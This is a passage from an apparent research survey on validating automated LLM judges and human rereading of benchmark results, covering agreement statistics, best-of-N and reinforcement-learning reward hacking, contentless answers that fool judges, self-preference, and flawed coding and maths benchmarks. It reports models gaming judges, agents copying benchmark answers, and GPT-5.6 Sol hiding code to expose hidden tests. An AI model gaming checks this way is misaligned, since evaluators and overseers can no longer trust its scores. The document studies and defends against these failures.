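Huidrom and Belz conclude that a group of judges can help decide which human study to believe. That is plausible, particularly for the meeting summaries, where the panels, the original study and one repetition all correlated between 0.89 and 0.99. The first comparison is much weaker because it rests on three systems, and a random order of three would match the original one time in six. The panels also shared models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The finding also complicates validating a judge, since the same judges would have passed against one group of competent readers and failed against the other.

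Readers' strictness matters even in small samples. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), people checked 50 responses for appropriate uncertainty. The researcher and one clinician agreed on 47 (kappa 0.88), but that clinician and a second one agreed much less (kappa 0.47). A coefficient less sensitive to lopsided verdicts gave 0.50, so lopsidedness explained little of the low agreement. All four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and counting a two-two split among them as a pass didn't help. Requiring unanimity looked better, though 50 responses are too few to establish that.

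### Modelling the grader along with the answers

Studying each bias separately produces results that are hard to combine. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, proposes putting the possible causes of a score into one regression. In its running example, a researcher and an automated grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10.

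The model assumes that each score reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, which nine estimated cutpoints divide into ten bands. In the simplest version, the position depends only on who is grading:

position = β₀ + β₁ × grader, where grader is +1 for the machine and −1 for the human

The difference between the two graders is 2β₁. If it is −0.5 and the researcher gives a 7 or better half of the time, the machine does so about 38% of the time. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for the difference instead of a single number. The researcher also checks whether the model fits better with a grader term than without one.

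Adding terms to the analysis can answer further questions. A term for the model that wrote each answer makes it possible to compare the models and check the automated judge in one analysis. An interaction between grader and writer shows whether the judge favours particular models, including its own family, and a term for length shows whether it gives long answers higher scores. Terms for individual answers help separate random disagreement from a consistent tendency. The interaction lets the difference between graders vary by model, which addresses the problem in Fiedler's biology case, where the judge was harsher on one model than on the other. Estimating it still requires human scores for each model.

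All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to fit the models but not how real graders behave. The paper also suggests treating a grader effect within 0.18 on the hidden scale as negligible, which is loose for aggregate claims. A shift of 0.18 raises a 50% chance of reaching a given score to 54.5%, a larger change than many reported improvements between systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the framework, advises evaluators to establish a grader's reliability for the specific task they are evaluating.

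### The case for replacing readers

An evaluator choosing between an automated judge and human readers has to compare the judge with the available readers, who make mistakes and disagree. If two clinicians agree with a kappa of only 0.47, it is unreasonable to reject a judge for not agreeing perfectly with either of them. When OpenAI inspected factual disagreements for GPT-5, as described earlier, it found that the model was right more often than the people.

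Some judges now do very well by this standard. Zhang and Coston's judge had a kappa of at least 0.8 in all 20 checks on the six older models. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs, with a kappa of 0.88, even though the judges' built-in reasoning was off or kept to a minimum. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 between three judges and the human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote scored 0.74, no better than the best judge alone, and agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for embellishment to 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help.

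The alternative annotator test turns the argument into a decision rule. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses it as the main criterion for whether a judge can replace a reviewer who grades without knowing who wrote the answer. To illustrate this kind of comparison, suppose three readers and a judge grade the same 100 answers. The first reader agrees with the second on 78 and with the third on 80, while the judge agrees with the second on 82 and with the third on 83. On this evidence, someone willing to rely on the first reader has no reason to reject the judge.

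*BenGER* reports several other statistics because each catches a fault the others miss. If a judge marks every answer two points too low, its scores still correlate perfectly with the readers' scores, and only the average size of the deviations shows the error. Good correlation also doesn't ensure that the judge and the readers agree on which answers pass, so the paper includes kappa on pass or fail. All of the judge's figures have to be read against the reviewers' own consistency, which sets the ceiling.

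A judge that can replace one reader may still be unable to replace a group of readers. Suppose readers differ in leniency, and their individual pass rates are typically five points above or below the average. If 25 readers share the work, their differences largely cancel, and the combined rate is typically off by about one point. A judge as good as a typical reader applies the same five-point bias to all 100,000 answers. The case for replacing readers with a judge is therefore strongest for individual verdicts and weakest for the aggregate rate, though correcting the judge's average error takes only a small labelled sample.

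### Consistency is not accuracy

Critics who draw on measurement theory object that many validations test whether a judge is consistent and then treat it as accurate. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would carry no information about which answer was better. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs and also showed each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency between runs on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also chose one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each half the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 37% of pairs.

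Agreement among several judges has the same limitation. In the study of human rights cases, three automated judges and the human annotators all ranked the settings identically on every criterion. But in their scores for individual cases, the judges agreed more closely with one another than with the average of the three human annotators.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) extends the objection to statistics borrowed from educational testing. One is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when a judge's scores on different items move together. Shared errors also raise it, so a judge that rewards length on every item will have a high alpha partly because of that bias. Another statistic divides the variance in true quality by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's error. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the result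 is 0.8. If the same judge scores a set of more similar answers, whose true quality has a variance of 0.25, the result drops to 0.5. Feuer and colleagues had taken values below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, though the value depends partly on which answers they gave it. The paper instead recommends measuring a false-accept rate and a false-reject rate for each line of a checklist, which requires reference labels.

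### What a validation has to include

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol: reporting chance-corrected agreement alongside raw agreement, showing every pair in both orders, repeating the judging at least three times, using at least two benchmarks of different kinds, and checking for position bias whenever consistency exceeds 0.95. These steps would catch Qwen 3 8B. But if failures were more common in the benchmarks than in the outputs being evaluated, the protocol might miss the judge that called every response faithful, because no step requires labels for any of the evaluated outputs.

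The human-labeled sample has to include enough bad outputs. Estimating a specificity of about 0.7 to within ten points takes roughly 80 of them, and if 3% of outputs are bad, readers would need to go through about 2,700 random outputs. Zhang and Coston's second sample, chosen for difficulty, exposes weaknesses with less reading, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary outputs. Reading more of the outputs the judge rejects can't reveal the failures it missed, because those are all among the outputs it accepted. A stratified sample can draw more heavily on accepted outputs that seem likely to be bad, for instance because a second judge rejected them.

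## Experiments: outputs selected or trained to satisfy the judge

The validations described so far test a judge on outputs it did not influence. Developers also use judges to filter answers, pick the best of several attempts and train new models. Error rates measured on ordinary outputs then no longer apply, because the judge has influenced which outputs are produced or kept.

### Regenerating until the judge accepts

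Suppose the system in the worked example regenerates each answer until the judge accepts it. The pass rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the true rate rises only from 50% to 75%, because 75% of accepted answers are good. This improvement takes only 1.67 attempts per answer on average, but the pass rate now overstates the true rate by 25 points instead of 10. Because the judge accepts every final answer, good or bad, its sensitivity on those answers is 1 and its specificity is 0, so J is zero.

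The 75% also assumes that every new attempt has an even chance of being good. Suppose instead that the system always answers half of the questions well and the other half badly. Regeneration then swaps rejected bad answers for bad answers that the judge accepts, and the true rate stays at 50%. Labels from before the regeneration look the same in both cases, so no correction that uses them can be right in both:

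| | Every attempt has an even chance | Half the questions always go badly |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 75% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 100% | 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen, old labels | 117% | 117% |
| Prediction-powered inference, old labels | 90% | 90% |
| PPI++, old labels | 75% | 75% |
| 500 new readings | 75% ± 3.8 | 50% ± 4.4 |

The judge gives every final answer the same verdict, so it can't reduce the number of new readings, but a record of the attempts does help. In the second case, only one in eight of the answers that took more than one attempt is good, so an evaluator could read more of those answers and weight the results.

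### Keeping the highest score

If the judge gives scores, a developer can generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. This favours rare answers that the judge overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores above every good answer. A random sample of 500 answers taken before selection would contain none of these bad answers 61% of the time. After selection, they would make up 9.5% of the output at best-of-100 and 63% at best-of-1,000.

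*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and a second "gold" model that stood in for the truth. Optimizing too hard for the first model's score eventually lowered the gold score, with both best-of-N and training. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true score likewise rose and then collapsed as N grew, while the judged score kept rising. A better reward model raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt, fitted the peak gain to the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used in training. That square root grows by only 40% when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000.

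An imperfect judge does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same bonus to every answer still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N loses nothing. The problem arises when the judge's errors favour particular kinds of answer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models and found that drawing an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, gave only modest protection compared with always taking the top-scoring one.

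Developers also select for outputs that satisfy the judge when they revise a system's instructions to raise its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a revision that raised the judged quality of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The judge's instructions can also overfit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

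### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge scores them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so a rare kind of answer can become the usual one.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge model decided which criteria an answer met. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results.

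Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. During training, the score it gave climbed steeply while the panel's levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end.

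However, the stronger judge did not make up for the rubric's flaws. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. The researchers trained each combination only once, and their panel may miss the same problems as the judges.

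Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same test answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the model did.

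*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation, rewarding it when a judge found the line close in meaning to the real one and equally complete. The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two human annotators then compared the model's lines with the real ones in 100 conversations without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time, but they never preferred the judge-trained model's line, because it had become wordy and over-accommodating. Training directly on the real replies raised the win rate to about 47%. The test is small, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

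Training against a judge can also produce gains that people confirm. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four automated judges preferred the trained model in 57% to 62% of comparisons. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote which answer, preferred it by majority vote in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The raters were few and not experts. Judged and independent scores also rose together early in Yang and colleagues' runs, so the length of training may explain some of the difference between the studies.

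Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The scores with and without the bonus diverged in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the model did not find the bias during training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

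### Answers with no content

Some judges mark answers with no content as correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases, which the judge marked as correct even though it had the reference answer. They then tested ten such responses, made up of blanks, punctuation marks and phrases that announce a solution without giving one, on five sets of questions.

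| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Repaired judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human labels on 500 ordinary answers, so it would have passed a conventional validation. The repaired judges are two smaller Qwen models trained on 160,000 graded answers, plus 20,000 opening sentences that were cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. Their agreement with human labels stayed high, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.87.

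Two common remedies were unreliable. The first, asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The second, hiding the question so that the judge compared only the response and the reference answer, worked almost perfectly with Qwen2.5-72B on school arithmetic but cut the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning.

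A flaw in the judge affects training only if the model happens to produce answers that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines exposure as the rate at which a model produces a given kind of contentless answer multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The study included 36 training runs with seven judges, while a hidden rule-based checker measured the true score. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

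A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers poorly predicted whether training would exploit it. Six of the judges had balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.93 to 0.99 on those answers. Training exploited the more accurate of two related judges (0.979) in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one (0.933) in only one. A judge's measured specificity mostly reflects mistakes the model already makes, and the untrained model gave contentless answers only 19 times in 174,760. Because such answers were so rare, Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in the model's earlier training. Without planting, no run went wrong within 300 steps.

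Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt, and on a hard problem an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded. The judge xVerify accepted each test string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no training run exploited it.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favor its own text or text from models by the same developer. Higher scores for its own answers don't prove bias, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgments of the same answers. If a judge gives its own answers 8 and other models' answers 7, but the gold judgment of its own answers is 7.6, the raw gap is 1 point and the bias is 0.4.

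*UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one benchmark, the self-ratings ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them, and on a second dataset from 21% below to 56% above. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality with a statistical model and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. Claude and GPT judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges of images and text and found a positive preference in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models.

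Self-preference was small when judges checked short factual answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) counted cases in which a model accepted its own answer while every other judge rejected it, and found few for Llama 3.1 8B. Judges may recognise their own outputs by style, and short answers leave little room for it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds the text.

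Even a moderate preference can change a comparison. If the judge in the worked example accepted 40% of bad answers from related systems instead of 30%, a related system with a true rate of 50% would pass 65% of the time, and an unrelated one with the same true rate would pass 60% of the time. Using a judge from a third company removes this advantage but may introduce another.

### Defences and their limits

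Developers can hide some of the criteria. Yang and colleagues withheld a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every training step, so meeting any single criterion was not guaranteed to earn a reward. Late in training, the stronger judge's score was six to seven points higher on science questions and one to two points higher on medical ones than with full rubrics. The science score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with full rubrics.

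Scores from a judge kept out of training can show when to stop. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against the weak judge, its score was highest at or near the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. Because the panel is expensive, they also tried a signal that needs no outside judge, which compares the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its context. This signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. But a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the panel's best score has used the panel to select the model, so any published rate should come from readers or judges who had no part in that choice.

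Fresh labels during training work better than either, at least where a reliable check exists. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that training that uses only the judge's own record cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct answers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added outside information by running full test suites on some of the programs that had passed a weaker test. Their starting model cheated the weaker test in 24% of its answers, and checking a third of the passing answers brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps.

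The result depended on which answers they checked and how they scored the cheats they caught. They first checked prompts where few of the 16 answers passed, because a cheat is reinforced most strongly when few other answers pass. They also gave a caught cheat a lower reward than an honest failure. If every passing answer to a prompt is a cheat and the check only lowers each cheat's reward to that of a failure, all the answers score the same and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When they chose answers to check at random, with the same budget rule and penalty, 36% to 56% of answers were still cheats.

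Essays and medical advice have no full test suite, so people would have to supply those verdicts. If each step had 256 answers, as in the programming experiment, and half of them passed, checking a third of the passing answers at three minutes each would take about two hours per step. Estimating the final model's true rate would still require a new random sample of its answers.

A narrow check can be an easy way to close a known gap. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code that overwhelmed the judge. A style check stopped this. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens after such a patch. In four further runs, they used a rule to block one contentless pattern. In three of those runs, the model went on to exploit a different pattern, which the team had predicted before training.

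## Studies that reread work which automated checks had accepted

Bad outputs can get past an automatic check even when no model has trained against it. Software tests may miss a bug, and an answer key may contain a wrong answer. Some researchers therefore have competent people read work that a check has already judged, and count how many verdicts the readers reverse.

In the worked example, people who reread 200 randomly chosen accepted answers would reverse about 50 verdicts, or 25%. To find good answers that the judge rejected, they would also need to reread a sample of the rejected answers.

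A study of agreement between judges and readers could also produce the 25%, provided its labelled sample came from the population in the claim. But such studies need reference labels that are treated as true, and these often come from the benchmark itself. Fiedler, for instance, scored his judges against a benchmark's answer key. If a key is wrong, a judge that makes the same mistakes gets a perfect score. People can catch errors in the key by rereading the test items. By rereading the outputs, they can also apply the criterion that matters in practice, such as whether a software project would use a piece of code, instead of the narrower one that a machine can check.

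### Code that had passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, and AI companies long quoted scores on it when they released new models. Each task comes from a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if hidden tests that failed before the original fix now succeed and hidden tests that already worked still do.

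For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit research group METR recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects, who decide which changes those projects adopt. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adopting it.) They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason. Nobody told them which patches came from a model.

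The same reviewers also judged 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had long since reviewed and adopted. They accepted only 68% of these. This is a reason for caution about every study of this kind, because some of the reversals come from the reviewers' strictness or mood.

The maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the models' patches that had passed the tests. METR divided this by 0.68 to correct for the maintainers' strictness, giving about 55%, and concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. The gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 35 percentage points across the five models before the correction and 24 after it.

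The correction is uncertain. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its intervals. If the true figure were 55%, the corrected rejection rate for passing patches would be about a third, and at 81% it would be a little over half. The correction also assumes that careless or overly strict rejections are equally common for human and machine patches. The human patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers could have recognised some of them, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

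Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the reported problem, broke other code, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two problems, but they weren't written to measure style. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, though more of its rejected patches failed only on quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

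Only four reviewers took part, two for the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each for the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since one person made all the pytest decisions, the larger gap could mean that its tests are weaker or that its reviewer is stricter. The published standard error for the overall gap, 2.7 points, is calculated as if the patches were independent, but the same 95 tasks recur for each model and the same four people made every decision, so the real uncertainty is larger.

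The review also differed from ordinary practice, sometimes in the models' favour. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, but had no automatic style checks to help them. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after the first review. METR does not claim the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. All five models are now at least a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the newest ones.

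The choice of criterion matters even more when evaluators convert a score into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. METR is confident that the maintainers' acceptance rate is lower than the test score, but not that it is rising more slowly. The acceptance rate appeared to rise about 10 points a year more slowly, but the difference was only 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best available at their release.

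### Tests that reject correct patches

Automated checks can also reject good work. The maintainers read the other 31 patches, which had failed the tests, and found acceptable patches for only one of the 27 tasks involved. This suggests that wrongful rejections are uncommon, although the 31 patches were not a random sample and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a rereading of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they found. OpenAI judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

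In 49 tasks, a patch could pass only if it matched implementation details that the description left out. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description did not request. For example, one original patch fixed three reported problems in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the description included only one. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

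The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI reread, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct patches makes a model fail, so choosing tasks this way overrepresents faulty ones, just as users' flags overrepresented bad answers in the earlier example. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500, and this is a minimum because nobody reread the other 362.

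The choice of tasks also determines which faults an audit can find. Few of the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently can have tests that reject every correct patch, but tests that accept faulty patches would be concentrated there because models pass them easily. An audit of failures therefore misses the fault that METR's maintainers kept finding. Together, the two studies suggest that tests err in both directions, and nobody has measured the net effect on a model's score.

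Memorised answers also affect the scores. If the 82 tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. One needed a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some of them. For such tasks, a passed test may show only that the model had seen the answer.

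OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it publishes its own test runs.

### When a filter chooses what people read

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also had many broken tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then audited the flagged tasks separately. In the first, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, examined the tasks and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decisions. This group judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In the second,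 five software engineers reviewed each task, and the group judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages refer to the whole set, but they assume that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound. Neither group read those tasks. If one in ten of them were broken, there would be about 45 more broken tasks and the engineers' figure would rise to 40%. Reading a random 100 of the 445 would have put a bound on the error. If all 100 had been sound, the rule of three would put the number of missed tasks at no more than about 13.

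The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests raise a model's score by accepting incomplete patches, while overly strict tests lower it. We therefore can't tell from the 30% whether a model that scores 80.3% should have scored higher or lower.

An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had found the same fault earlier. It was posted on the discussion site LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation and examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. Its main criticism is that the tests are too lenient. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an address. In another task, a correct patch would fail the tests, because they had been copied from a version of the project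 in which the operator "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of".

A random draw includes tasks that models pass easily, so it can catch lenient tests that an audit of failures would miss. The post's weakness is that Claude wrote the analyses it quotes, and one person checked them. A reader who says he audited the whole set replied that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is below OpenAI's figure, but it counts only one kind of fault. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

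### Errors in the mathematics problems

Rereading one test item can correct the verdict on every model that attempted it, so a few hundred careful readings can change thousands of scores. One example is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer marks the answer right or wrong. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours.

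In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real and said that people would check them all. It released the corrected set in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI corrected or deleted 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%).

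Every model scored higher on the corrected set, but the models ranked in much the same order, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had therefore mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong, for all models alike. Claims that one model was better than another at these problems largely still held, but estimates of the share of such problems a model could solve were too low, by a wide margin for strong models. If all 147 errors had turned correct answers into failures, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 58%.

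Experts wrote and reviewed the problems, but the errors still lasted until a systematic review. The final count of 42% is higher than the third that the first AI-assisted pass had flagged, so that pass may have missed some errors, although the final count may include less serious ones.

### How agents reach their results

An AI agent works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, but most tests of agents check only the final state. Two agents can reach the same state, one by doing the task and the other by looking up the answer. Telling them apart requires reading the logs, the step-by-step records of what each agent did.

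Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. The logs came to 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments), which would take one person about 125,000 hours to read at an ordinary speed. The team instead had a language model search the logs of four benchmarks with a tool called Docent.

Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents had looked up the correct answer in the benchmark itself, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench Airline, where agents book flights for simulated customers, some had used the wrong credit card. The researchers also found that one scaffold (the program that gives a model its instructions and tools) in their own evaluation had leaked data that invalidated the results. They excluded it after spending a significant amount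 on the runs.

Reading the logs can also reveal that a score is too low. In one benchmark, agents were told not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then found answers but withheld them because they were not sure the evidence was sufficient.

A later study by other researchers, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), traced four errors in published agent rankings using only public files, without running an agent. Three concerned the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them from their own archive and added notices within five weeks. One involved TAU-bench Airline, where the published figures suggested that a general-purpose agent does much worse than one written for the benchmark. The paper explains that the parts of a testing system change every few weeks, so a public ranking accumulates results from different versions. Even a correct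 and openly announced scoring change can reorder a ranking. When the maintainers of a related benchmark regraded its results, one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### One model, three time horizons

Readers who find shortcuts in the logs have to decide how to score them. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

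The estimate of Sol's time horizon then depended almost entirely on the treatment of those attempts:

| Attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The spread is so wide because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. The suite has few long tasks, so changing the verdict on several of them moves the point where the curve crosses 50% by a large factor. Discarding the disputed attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five working years.

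Every row counts an attempt with undetected cheating as a success, so the top and bottom rows are not true limits on the answer. An evaluator would get true limits by counting 50 skipped answers first as all good and then as all bad. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It also says that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate in these tests may not carry over to other work.

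### Reviewers who expect faults, and reviewers that are models

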